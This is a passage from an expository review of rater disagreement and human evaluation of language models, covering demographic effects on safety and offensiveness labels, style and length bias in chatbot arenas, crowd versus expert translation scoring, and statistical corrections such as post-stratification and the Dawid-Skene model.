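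Homan and colleagues analysed these ratings together with ratings from a second part of DICES, in which raters in India and the United States judged 990 conversations. Their statistical model gives each rater and conversation its own baseline before it estimates the effect of demographic traits. Race had no clear effect on its own, but combinations of traits did. East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either sex to report a problem.

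These results need some caution. The East Asian category had only 24 people, men and women combined, so the estimate for women is based on very few people. Allowing traits to combine also didn't change the share of variation that the whole model explained, which stayed at 60.4%. The percentages for the lynching exchange come from 9 of 25 White raters and 16 of 23 Black raters, and the researchers picked the exchange as an illustration. Among 350 conversations, chance alone would produce about four gaps of that size. A real difference is easy to believe given the subject, but the example doesn't show how common such gaps are.

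### Comparisons across countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) is the largest cross-national dataset of this kind. Its 4,309 participants, from 21 countries in eight regions, each rated 40 of 4,554 English social media comments on a five-point scale of offensiveness. They also answered a 36-statement questionnaire about moral values such as care, loyalty and purity. At least three people from each region rated every comment.

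Davani and colleagues measured how much raters agreed with others in their own region and with raters elsewhere. They repeated this for six clusters of raters, grouped by similar moral values. In the table, 0 means no more agreement than chance, as with alpha.

| Group of raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 |
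| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| China and its cultural neighbours | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Most united moral cluster | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Least united moral cluster | 0.07 | 0.10 |

In six of the eight regions, people agreed with one another significantly more than with people from other regions. But agreement was close to chance in both cases, so people disagreed nearly as much within a region as between regions. The choice of comments explains some of this disagreement, since half of them came from material that earlier raters had disagreed about.

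*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites Davani and colleagues for the claim that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. The agreement figures don't support that ranking. One cluster of annotators with similar moral values was more distinctive than any region, but only one of the six moral clusters had significantly more agreement among its members than with outsiders.

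Members of a group can agree less with each other than with outsiders. *GRASP* (2023) reports this for raters aged 18 to 30 in India and its cultural neighbours, with agreement scores of 0.063 within the group and 0.100 with everyone else. This happens when a group's opinions are more spread out than other people's. Two members may then hold opposite extremes, while an outsider near the middle is not far from either. It would also happen if the group's members rated less consistently.

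Some differences between countries may also come from language. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) reports that American raters agree more often with British raters than with Singaporean ones about what counts as hate speech. British and American raters share values, but they also know many of the same insults and idioms. In D3CODE, raters from North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they didn't understand about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in China and its neighbours. The first three regions have the most native English speakers, so their raters are unlikely to have understood less. They may have been more willing to admit confusion, in which case some of the other regions' labels are guesses about unfamiliar English.

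### Raters from the group a post is about

A rater's identity should affect labels more when a post is about the rater's own group. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ModelCitizens* with 6,822 items about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Most items combined a post with an invented conversation. Three raters from the group and three from outside it judged how toxic each item would be to that group. The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of the items.

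Much of that disagreement would have occurred even if the groups did not differ. Alpha averaged about 0.36. At that level of agreement, by a rough calculation, two panels of three people from the same population would reach different verdicts on about a quarter of the items.

The direction of the disagreements is better evidence. Outsiders more often saw toxicity where group members saw none, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, by contrast, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian raters reported. But the Asian panel found the statement that all Asians love kung fu movies harmless in a friendly conversation, while the outside panel labelled it differently.

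Suvarna and colleagues propose using the targeted group's labels as the standard. But *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that communities have reclaimed, argues that a simple split between insiders and outsiders misses the range of views within an identity group. One gay man may use a reclaimed slur affectionately while another hears only the insult, so a panel of three insiders can't represent the group's range of views.

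### Can a rater's background predict their labels?

The ecological fallacy is inferring what an individual will do from their group's average. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group membership helps to predict individual raters' labels. They used 111,780 labels that 5,002 Americans had given to online comments, about 22 per person. Their basic model had a shared part that processed the text and a separate part for each rater, trained on that rater's labels. They then added parts shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation.

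The additions made no significant difference. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and here weights "toxic" and "non-toxic" equally, went from 68.0 to 67.7 for men and from 62.2 to 62.3 for women. When the researchers shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes, the scores were 67.6 and 62.4.

Demographic traits may still be informative despite this result, because the basic model had already learned from each rater's previous labels. If a woman's past labels show how she judges comments, her gender may add nothing. A harder test is to predict the labels of raters who are not in the model's training data.

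In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether information about a rater helps predict their labels. They used 147,297 labels from 2,614 Americans, on tasks that included offensiveness, politeness and the safety ratings from DICES. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's label from the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text with a number identifying the rater. For raters who also appeared in the training data, the four traits improved predictions slightly and the identifying number improved them much more. For new raters, the traits barely improved predictions over the text alone.

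The small gain for familiar raters came mostly from people with a unique combination of traits. If the data include only one Black woman in her early forties with a particular degree, those four traits are enough to identify her. There was no consistent gain for combinations that many raters shared.

Other studies find more value in traits. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that Fleisig and colleagues (2023) got better predictions from demographic traits than from identifying numbers, which did worse than the text alone. Gordon and colleagues (2022) reported that a model with both kinds of information did substantially better than one with only traits, but they didn't test identifying numbers alone. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, used no traits. They learned a profile of each rater from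 that person's labels, which improved predictions of individual labels by one to three points on three datasets.

The negative results also have limits. The 2025 experiment used four broad traits and only American raters, so it could not test the effect of nationality or moral values. The DICES ratings came from only 104 people, too few for a model to learn much about how any combination of traits relates to ratings.

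### Why both findings can be true

A difference between groups can be statistically clear but little help in predicting one person's label. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another would flag a comment. With 1,000 raters from each group, the ten-point gap is more than four times its standard error, so chance alone would rarely produce it. But someone who guesses each rater's label from their group will be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

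The choice of items also matters. Studies that find large effects often select posts about the raters' own group, whereas Orlikowski and colleagues used mostly general material. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out across a dataset, as they would if we combined ModelCitizens' posts about women with its posts about Asian people. Raters' race could strongly affect labels for the lynching exchange but barely affect those for the average conversation in DICES.

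Broad traits are also a poor substitute for the attitudes behind a label. In Sap and colleagues' data, a rater's race was a poor guide to their racist beliefs or their views on free speech, and these attitudes were far more strongly associated with the ratings than race was. Some labels can't be predicted from any stable characteristic of the rater. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four tasks.

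The difference between groups usually matters most for a benchmark, because it makes an item's score depend on who was recruited. Who the raters are is therefore relevant even though group membership predicts individual labels only weakly. Because that prediction is weak, one woman or one Black rater shouldn't be taken to represent everyone in the same category.

### What should the label represent?

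Röttger and colleagues distinguish two ways to collect labels in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022). Descriptive labelling asks raters for their own view ("Do you find this comment hateful?"), so that researchers can study the range of beliefs. Prescriptive labelling asks everyone to apply the same belief, usually by following detailed guidelines ("Does this comment break rule 4?"). Röttger and colleagues advise dataset creators to choose one and say which. If raters get an incomplete rule and are told to use their judgement for the rest, their labels are hard to interpret as either.

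The argument for prescriptive labels, which use fixed rules to set one correct answer, is strongest when somebody must act on them. A website either removes a comment or leaves it up, and its users can reasonably expect the same decision for similar comments. They can also read a published rule, appeal to it and campaign to change it, which they can't do with raters' private opinions. Fixed rules can also protect people whom most raters would overlook. If the DICES specialists were right about half of the conversations that only they labelled unsafe, majority voting would have passed about 50 unsafe conversations out of 350.

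The main objection to written labelling rules is that somebody has to write them. In *The Consensus Trap*, a 2026 review of 346 papers, Munir, Mah and colleagues argue that labelling projects often treat Western norms as universal. They add that badly paid raters try to guess what the client wants, because an honest but unusual answer may cost them money. Sap and colleagues note that researchers have found bias against African American English in some datasets whose raters had detailed definitions of toxicity. A defender of written rules can answer that the remedy for a bad rule is a better one, and that writing a rule down at least makes the mistake visible. That answer is convincing only if the people affected have some say in the rule.

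Xu and colleagues argue that datasets should preserve legitimate variation as an end in itself, because it reflects the plurality of human values. Publishing individual labels also has a practical advantage, since readers can calculate the majority from them but can't recover them from the majority alone. Where a single decision is unavoidable, Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish with it the dissenting opinions, which later courts can draw on.

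One objection is that preserving raters' standpoints also preserves prejudice. A rater may sincerely and consistently see nothing racist in any anti-Black post, which is a coherent standpoint. Carelessness can look like a standpoint too, since someone who carelessly clicks "safe" 350 times produces the same labels as someone who believes that no chatbot reply can do harm.

The reply is that recording a view doesn't endorse it, and that merging the labels makes prejudice harder to find without removing it. Sap and colleagues compared raters' judgements of anti-Black posts with the scores of PerspectiveAPI, a widely used toxicity detector. The correlation was 0.29 for raters with stronger racist beliefs and 0.17 for the others. The difference falls just short of significance (p = 0.056), but the researchers could look for it only because they had individual labels and knew the raters' attitudes.

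Researchers can look for careless raters using evidence that doesn't depend on the raters' opinions, such as implausibly fast answers or mistakes on control questions. The DICES team used timing, but also removed people who gave every conversation the same label. According to Homan and colleagues, the team also looked more closely at raters who disagreed with others unusually often. These last two criteria could exclude people who sincerely hold minority views, and Aroyo and colleagues accept that separating sincere beliefs from error needs more work.

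This reply is a good defence of storing all the labels, but a benchmark's designers still have to decide whether a system should earn credit when its output matches the prejudiced raters and contradicts everyone else.

A benchmark can instead estimate what a named population thinks. "Forty per cent of American adults find this comment offensive" is a factual claim with a margin of error, and people who disagree about the comment can still agree on whether the figure is right. This approach doesn't require the comment to have one correct label, and it gives a view held by half the population more weight than a view held by 1%. Xu and colleagues recommend using survey methods, which means defining the population, recruiting set numbers from its main groups and correcting the remaining imbalance with weights. They cite an analysis which found that, after 2022, developers of major language models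 almost stopped reporting who their raters were. Without that information, readers can't tell whose views the labels represent.

Choosing which population to survey means judging whose opinion should count. The users of a website, the residents of a country and the people a comment insults may give three different answers. Suvarna and colleagues choose the people insulted. In a national sample, a large majority could outvote them, and if the population is prejudiced, even an accurate survey will reproduce that prejudice. Davani and colleagues warn against basing policy directly on estimates of a group's opinion. A group's tendency to find more content offensive does not by itself mean that moderation rules should differ for that group.

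The three positions suit different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. Rules work for testing whether a system follows a policy, and a population estimate works for testing whether its outputs would offend the people who will read them. Each person's label is worth keeping in either case. But the instructions can't change after labelling, because people who were told to apply a rule haven't reported their own opinion.

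### Reweighting a lopsided panel

Suppose 80 of 100 raters belong to group A and 20 to group B, and that 20% of group A and 60% of group B flag a comment as offensive. The share of the whole panel that flags it is

$$0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.28 .$$

If the two groups are equally large in the population of interest, the panel gives group A too much influence. Survey researchers correct this by replacing the groups' shares of the panel with their shares of the population, a method called post-stratification:

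$$\hat{p} = \sum_g W_g\,\hat{p}_g = 0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.40 .$$

Here $W_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population and $\hat{p}_g$ is the share of its raters who flag the comment. This is the same as counting each rater in group A as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 raters and each one in group B as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

The correction raises the estimate from 28% to 40%, but the majority label is still "not offensive". The label would change only if group B made up more than three quarters of the population. A benchmark that publishes only majority labels can therefore hide a large imbalance among its raters.

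Reweighting also makes the result less precise, because it relies heavily on a few people. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 5.9 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for a panel recruited with 50 raters from each group. In a typical project with five raters per item, four might come from group A and one from group B. After reweighting, that one person's answer would decide half of the item's score, so it is better to recruit a balanced panel than to rely on reweighting.

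Weighting also can't correct for a group that is missing from the panel, or for raters who are unlike the rest of their group. Suppose 80% of group B would flag the comment, but the members who sign up for online labelling work are more tolerant and only 60% of them would. The true population figure is then 50%, but the weighted estimate is still 40%.

Finally, weighting corrects only for the characteristics that researchers choose. In Sap and colleagues' first study, giving Black and White raters equal weight would raise the average offensiveness score of the anti-Black posts by only about 0.1 on the five-point scale. Weighting by attitude could change the scores more, if the raters' attitudes differ from the population's. But it is harder, because researchers would need a representative survey to find out how common an attitude is, whereas a census already shows how many people belong to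 each age or racial group.

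## Which rater errors remain however many raters are asked?

Even a perfectly balanced panel gives a wrong answer if almost everyone on it makes the same mistake. Suppose an answer's true quality is $t$ and rater $i$ gives it the score

$$x_i = t + b + e_i .$$

Here $b$ is a bias that all the raters share, and $e_i$ is rater $i$'s random error, which is zero on average and has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the random errors are independent, the mean of $K$ raters has an expected squared error of

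$$E\left[(\bar{x} - t)^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K} .$$

With $b$ = 0.3 and $\sigma$ = 1, this is 0.29 for 5 raters and 0.10 for 100, and it never falls below 0.09. With 12 or more raters, bias makes up more than half of the total.

More raters can make the published result more misleading. Researchers usually calculate a 95% confidence interval from random error alone. With 5 raters, the interval is wide enough to contain the true value about 90% of the time. With 100 raters, it is much narrower but still centred too high, so it contains the true value only about 15% of the time.

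Agreement coefficients don't reveal errors that all raters share, and such errors may even raise them. Suppose the intraclass correlation for one rater is 0.5 and the raters' random error has a standard deviation of one point. If all the raters add a point to the half of the items with long answers, the correlation rises to 0.56, because the shared bias makes the items look more different than they are.

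Bias affects a ranking only if it favours some systems over others. If raters score every system 0.3 points too high, the gaps between systems are still correct, but if they do this only for the system that writes long answers, its score is inflated by 0.3 points relative to the others.

The number of people who give a label doesn't show whether it reflects bias or perspective. A rater with an unusual perspective has made no mistake by their own standards. A biased rater, such as one who wants the more accurate answer but picks a longer, wrong one, would probably change their mind after checking the facts. The majority can be biased, as in the example of Australia's capital, so researchers need evidence other than the votes to detect bias, such as a known answer, an experiment or a better-informed judge.

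### Confident answers and hidden errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer "how to" questions, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. One group of raters scored the overall quality of each output, another marked specific kinds of error, and a third judged how assertive the output was. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error.

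The raters found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. They missed more errors in assertive outputs and fewer in cautious ones. They also wrongly reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer in the cautious outputs, which tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Good agreement among raters would not have revealed this error. In an earlier experiment with ordinary outputs, the raters' chance-corrected agreement about factual errors was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues call good. However, their own judgements are an imperfect standard, because the researchers knew the hypothesis and could recognise a confident tone.

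In the same earlier experiment, raters sometimes saw an output that answered a different request. They scored it below the other output more than 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although neither depends on the request. A poor first impression seems to have affected their other judgements.

Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, argue that fluent writing produces an effect similar to the halo effect, because people tend to believe statements that are easy to read. They cite a 2021 study by Clark and colleagues as evidence that language models already wrote fluently enough to fool people. They also sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine used Likert scales to judge whether a model's answers were correct and complete. Such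 ratings may partly measure how well the answers read.

### Long wrong answers and short correct ones

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) measured how raters trade accuracy against length. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. The answers were about 50 or 100 words long, and some had factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. The researchers then edited the answers so that each had the intended faults. One answer with major errors recommended treating stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga.

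On Mechanical Turk, 377 raters compared the answers in pairs. Another 20 people, each with a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji called this second group experts and turned both groups' choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two answers have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the first should win a share of comparisons equal to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}} .$$

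| Type of answer | Crowd's rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

The crowd's ratings imply that a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one 58% of the time, whereas the experts' ratings imply that the short correct answer would win 69% of the time. Averaged over all six kinds of content, halving an answer's length lowered its crowd rating by 93 points. Adding several major errors to a correct answer lowered it by only about 50. The experts also preferred longer answers, but they penalised major errors more heavily than brevity.

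Raters who prefer a 100-word answer to a 50-word one aren't necessarily mistaken, because the longer answer may be more useful. Ranking false advice above true advice is harder to defend. Lack of effort may partly explain that ranking, since raters only had to wait 20 seconds before submitting, and most people need longer than that to read two 100-word answers. The experts' ratings are also imprecise, because each type of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

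These experiments used 2023 systems, which made more obvious errors than current ones, but later work has found similar preferences. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared models' answers to clinical cases and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer. Models that won more comparisons tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria, whether the case descriptions were short or long.

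### Style in public voting arenas

A voting arena is a website where anyone can type a request, read anonymous answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into a ranking, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength that predicts how often it wins. With hundreds of thousands of votes, random error becomes small relative to the effect of any preference that most voters share.

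In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to this calculation for one of the largest arenas. The probability that system A beats system B becomes

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \Delta_f .$$

The strengths of the two systems are $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$. For each feature $f$, such as length or the number of headings, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two answers and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly votes follow that difference. The calculation can estimate $\gamma_f$ because each system's style varies from answer to answer. If systems win more often when they write more than usual, the calculation attributes some of their wins to length instead of strength.

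Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading systems, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena's later *Sentiment Control* also adjusted for emoji and tone. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

Developers can take advantage of such preferences. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Arena. Arena's operators later said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The experimental version was among the models that fell in the rankings when Arena adjusted for tone and formatting.

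Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that users of the company's own chat service strongly preferred longer answers. An answer won 67% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the other answer, and only 20% when it was that much shorter. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth place to tenth.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the most detailed recent analysis, covers 137,293 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Among answers with all the necessary measurements, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 20% higher odds of winning. Also adjusting for length and language reduced this to 11%, because long answers tend to contain more bold text. A more varied vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds.

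These effects are small in a single vote. An 11% increase in the odds raises an answer's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 52.6%. But the models were close in strength and differed consistently in style, so the full adjustment moved 36 of them by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, while Mistral Large 2512, which uses heavy formatting, fell 33.

It is unclear whether the adjusted ranking is better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of performance that doesn't depend on arena votes. The rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation with six narrower benchmarks. None of these decreases was statistically clear, but if style were mainly a source of error, removing it should have raised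 the correlations.

Formatting could sway voters without improving an answer, or good systems could also be better at organising their answers. The votes fit both explanations. The researchers recommend an experiment that randomly varies the formatting while keeping the words the same.

The effect of length is not universal. In *SocialArena* (2026), where raters judged short role-playing replies, the winner was longer in only 51% of comparisons. Raters had detailed criteria and had to justify every choice, which may have helped. But the replies typically differed by only a few tokens, so raters had little difference in length to be biased by.

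### Errors that only specialists notice

Raters may also share an error because none of them has the skill to avoid it. The machine translation competition WMT had this problem when its scores placed good human translations below machine output. To examine it, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had crowd raters and professional translators score the same translations from 0 to 6. For English to German, each passage received one score from a pool of 276 crowd raters and three from a pool of six professionals.

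| English-to-German translation | Crowd's mean | Professionals' mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.15 |
| Weakest human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 | 0.72 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 1.16 |
| Weakest machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 1.53 |

The differences between the crowd's scores and the professionals' grow as the translations get worse, which suggests that the crowd overlooked many errors that professionals notice, rather than being equally lenient with every translation. Because of these differences, the crowd ranked the best machine translation above the weakest human one, while the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine one.

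More crowd raters would not have fixed this. Each mean covers 1,418 passages, so even if individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error would be about 0.04, or somewhat more because each person scored several passages. That is far too small to explain differences of more than a point.

The crowd's ranking was still useful for German but much less so for Chinese to English. Freitag and colleagues also had professionals mark every error, as WMT later did. For German, the published rankings give a rank correlation of 0.90 between the crowd's scores and this detailed marking. For Chinese to English, the correlation is 0.32, compared with almost 1 for professionals who used the simple scale. A crowd can therefore rank well enough on one task and poorly on a very similar one, and you can't tell which from its scores alone.

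*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) cites a study of 11 languages by Castilho and colleagues that found error in the same direction. Crowd raters scored machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little of the text. Castilho and colleagues suggest that people without translation training miss subtle faults and so accept translations they find hard to improve.

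Newer work on other tasks also finds weaknesses in crowd labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 165 Americans repeat labelling tasks from published political science papers. The crowd agreed with other human coders less than language models did, on both easy and difficult tasks. This low agreement could come from random error, which a larger panel would reduce, rather than from bias. The translation scores are stronger evidence of bias because so little random error remains in them.

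### Order, instructions and the website

Some shared errors come from how researchers present the task. If every rater sees system A's answer first, a habit of choosing the first answer will look like a preference for system A.

The size of this position effect varies. On Compar:IA, the answer on the left won 49.94% of decisive votes, which is indistinguishable from half. In *SocialArena*, raters chose the second option 43.6% of the time and the first 39.2%. Wu and Aji's experts also leaned towards the second answer. Wu and Aji contradict themselves about the crowd, describing it as almost unbiased in one place and as having a notable preference for the first answer in another.

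A change to a website can introduce a new bias. In March 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these comparisons favoured both the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena doesn't explain the second effect, but users may prefer an answer that continues in a familiar style.

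Waiting time may also affect ratings. On Scale AI's service, models that took longer to load did better after adjustment for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that users take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured difference between the models could explain the result.

Instructions can mislead all raters in the same way. Elangovan and colleagues discuss the question "Is there a dog in this image?", which doesn't say whether a toy dog or a wolf counts. If the guidelines included just one example of a wolf labelled as a dog, careful raters would label every other wolf as a dog too, and the most conscientious would do so most consistently.

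Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) found this problem in data for self-driving cars. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, they interviewed 20 experts from companies and research institutes, who described ambiguous instructions and insufficient guidance as recurring causes of error. One was unsure whether to label a pedestrian on a scooter as relevant. Another said that teams repeat their mistakes because nobody gives them feedback while they are labelling. The interviews show that the problem extends beyond language tasks, but not how common such errors are.

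Elangovan and colleagues recommend finding these gaps by having raters flag unclear items in a first round, then adding the resolved cases to the instructions before collecting the real labels. This deals with questions that raters think to ask, but it can't reveal a false assumption that everyone takes for granted.

### Raters who ask a language model

The formula at the start of this section assumes that raters' random errors are independent. That assumption fails if many raters get their answers from the same language model.

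If people who judge an item themselves are right 70% of the time, the majority of a large panel will almost certainly be right. But if a third of the panel copies a model that is wrong about the item, only about 47% of the panel (70% of the other two thirds) will give the right answer. With only two possible labels, the majority will then almost certainly be wrong, however large the panel is.

Copying also defeats the common quality check of removing raters with unusual answers. People who use the same model agree with each other perfectly, so researchers may remove some of the raters who did the work themselves. Raters who use different models may still share many errors. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 1 had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.51 with each other, compared with 0.08 between the crowd and the experts.

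Most estimates of how many raters use language models concern writing tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites Veselovsky and colleagues, who estimated in 2023 that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text. It also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, an online labour market, said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. Some participants may not have admitted it, so the true share could be higher.

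These figures probably overstate the problem for tasks that take a single click, where copying the item into a chatbot is slower than answering. They apply more directly to benchmarks such as SNLI, whose raters wrote sentences. Making raters justify their choices in writing, as some advise, can reveal careless judgements, but it also gives raters a reason to open a chatbot, which can supply a plausible justification for a wrong label.

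### What the remedies can and can't correct

Specialist labels on a sample of items allow researchers to estimate the bias and subtract it. If $d_j$ is the crowd's mean score for item $j$ minus the specialist's, and specialists check $m$ items, then

$$\hat{b} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j, \qquad SE(\hat{b}) = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. With a standard deviation of 0.8, a check of 64 items estimates the bias to within a standard error of 0.1. Subtracting the estimate replaces the $b^2$ of 0.09 with an error of about 0.01.

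However, subtracting the same number from every score can't change a ranking. In the German translations, the crowd's excess averaged about one point but ranged from 0.15 to 1.53, so researchers would have to check each system separately. An estimate from last year's systems may not apply to this year's.

Specialists have biases too. Wu and Aji's experts preferred longer answers and answers shown second. Comparing the crowd's ratings with specialists' ratings can't detect a bias that both groups share, because it cancels out in the difference.

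Better raters can be cheaper than they first appear, because researchers also have to pay for worse raters' unusable work. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" referred to one person or several, and had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowd raters. This raised the cost of 100 usable labels from about $41 to $93, compared with $69 for local students. The students were right 80.8% of the time and crowd raters who described themselves as experts in English 68.5%, though the pilot sample was too small to establish a difference.

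Showing the answers in random order prevents a preference for one side from favouring any system, but careless votes remain uninformative. Suppose a tenth of voters always choose the left-hand answer. A system that would win 60% of its comparisons among the other voters will win 59% overall, because it appears on the left half the time and so gets half of the careless votes. The systems are still ranked correctly, but the gaps between them shrink slightly.

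Hiding the systems' names prevents votes based on a company's reputation. Users still see length, tone and formatting, and they can sometimes find out which system they are talking to by asking it. Arena removes such conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes.

To keep accuracy and style from influencing each other in ratings, Wu and Aji had judges compare answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language. This made GPT-4's judgements of accuracy much better but did not significantly improve the crowd's. A separate question can't help raters who don't check the facts. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into individual claims and checking each one, which reduces the influence of a general impression but takes more work.

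Statistical control for style needs no new votes, but it corrects only for the features that researchers measure, and Arena's first version didn't include tone. Style may also affect votes differently from task to task. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying its usual style adjustment to the ranking of search systems after noticing that voters responded to style differently there.

The adjustment can also penalise real quality. If a system explains a difficult calculation step by step, the steps that make its answer better also make it longer, so adjusting for length takes away some of the credit. Zilinskas and colleagues found that models' changes in rating after adjustment correlated at −0.98 with how heavily they formatted their answers. This confirms that the method penalises formatting, but it can't show whether the formatting deserved a penalty.

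Some preferences for style are legitimate. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies (12,201 participants), which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues improved learning on average. The participants were studying teaching materials, not choosing between chatbots, but a reader who prefers a clearly organised answer may well be learning more from it. If an arena claims only to measure which answers people like, that preference is part of what it should measure.

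The same preference becomes a bias when the ranking is supposed to show which system is more accurate, because bold text and a confident tone don't make a statement true. A preference for the left-hand answer is a bias in either ranking, since an answer's position on the screen has nothing to do with its quality. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw rankings beside rankings adjusted for length and formatting, so that readers can see how much a system's rank depends on style.

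## Can disagreement be divided among its causes?

Each cause of disagreement needs a different remedy. More raters reduce the effect of slips, added context can make an item less ambiguous, and a more balanced panel changes whose perspectives count. Designers therefore need to know how much each cause contributes, which they can't learn from an agreement coefficient.

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Cleo label six comments for one project, while Dan, Eva and Finn label the same comments for another.

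| Comment | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eva | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| 2 | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| 3 | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| 4 | toxic | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless | toxic |
| 5 | harmless | toxic | harmless | harmless | harmless | toxic |
| 6 | harmless | harmless | toxic | harmless | harmless | toxic |

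Each comment gets the same number of "toxic" votes in both projects, so alpha is 0.37 in both. In one project, Ana, Ben and Cleo each cast one of the three lone votes, which we would expect if the last three comments are borderline or if everyone slips now and then. In the other, Finn casts all three and seems to have a lower threshold for toxicity. One person would cast all three lone votes by chance in one case out of nine, so three comments are weak evidence, but the same pattern over 300 comments would be hard to explain by chance.

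Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed why the difference between random and systematic errors matters for evaluation. They simulated 3,000 items with known labels, added errors, trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest. When the errors were random, the network's measured accuracy was lower than its true accuracy, because it was often right where the test label was wrong. When the simulated raters overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at low agreement its measured accuracy was too high. If the labels were hard to predict from the data, measured accuracy could be too high even when agreement was above the usual threshold of 0.8.

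### Estimating each rater's errors

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the best-known model for separating raters' errors from the truth. They designed it for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the right one. The model assumes that each item has one true label. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label to items of each true kind. If $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true label is $k$, and $\theta_{j,k,y}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives label $y$ to such an item, then

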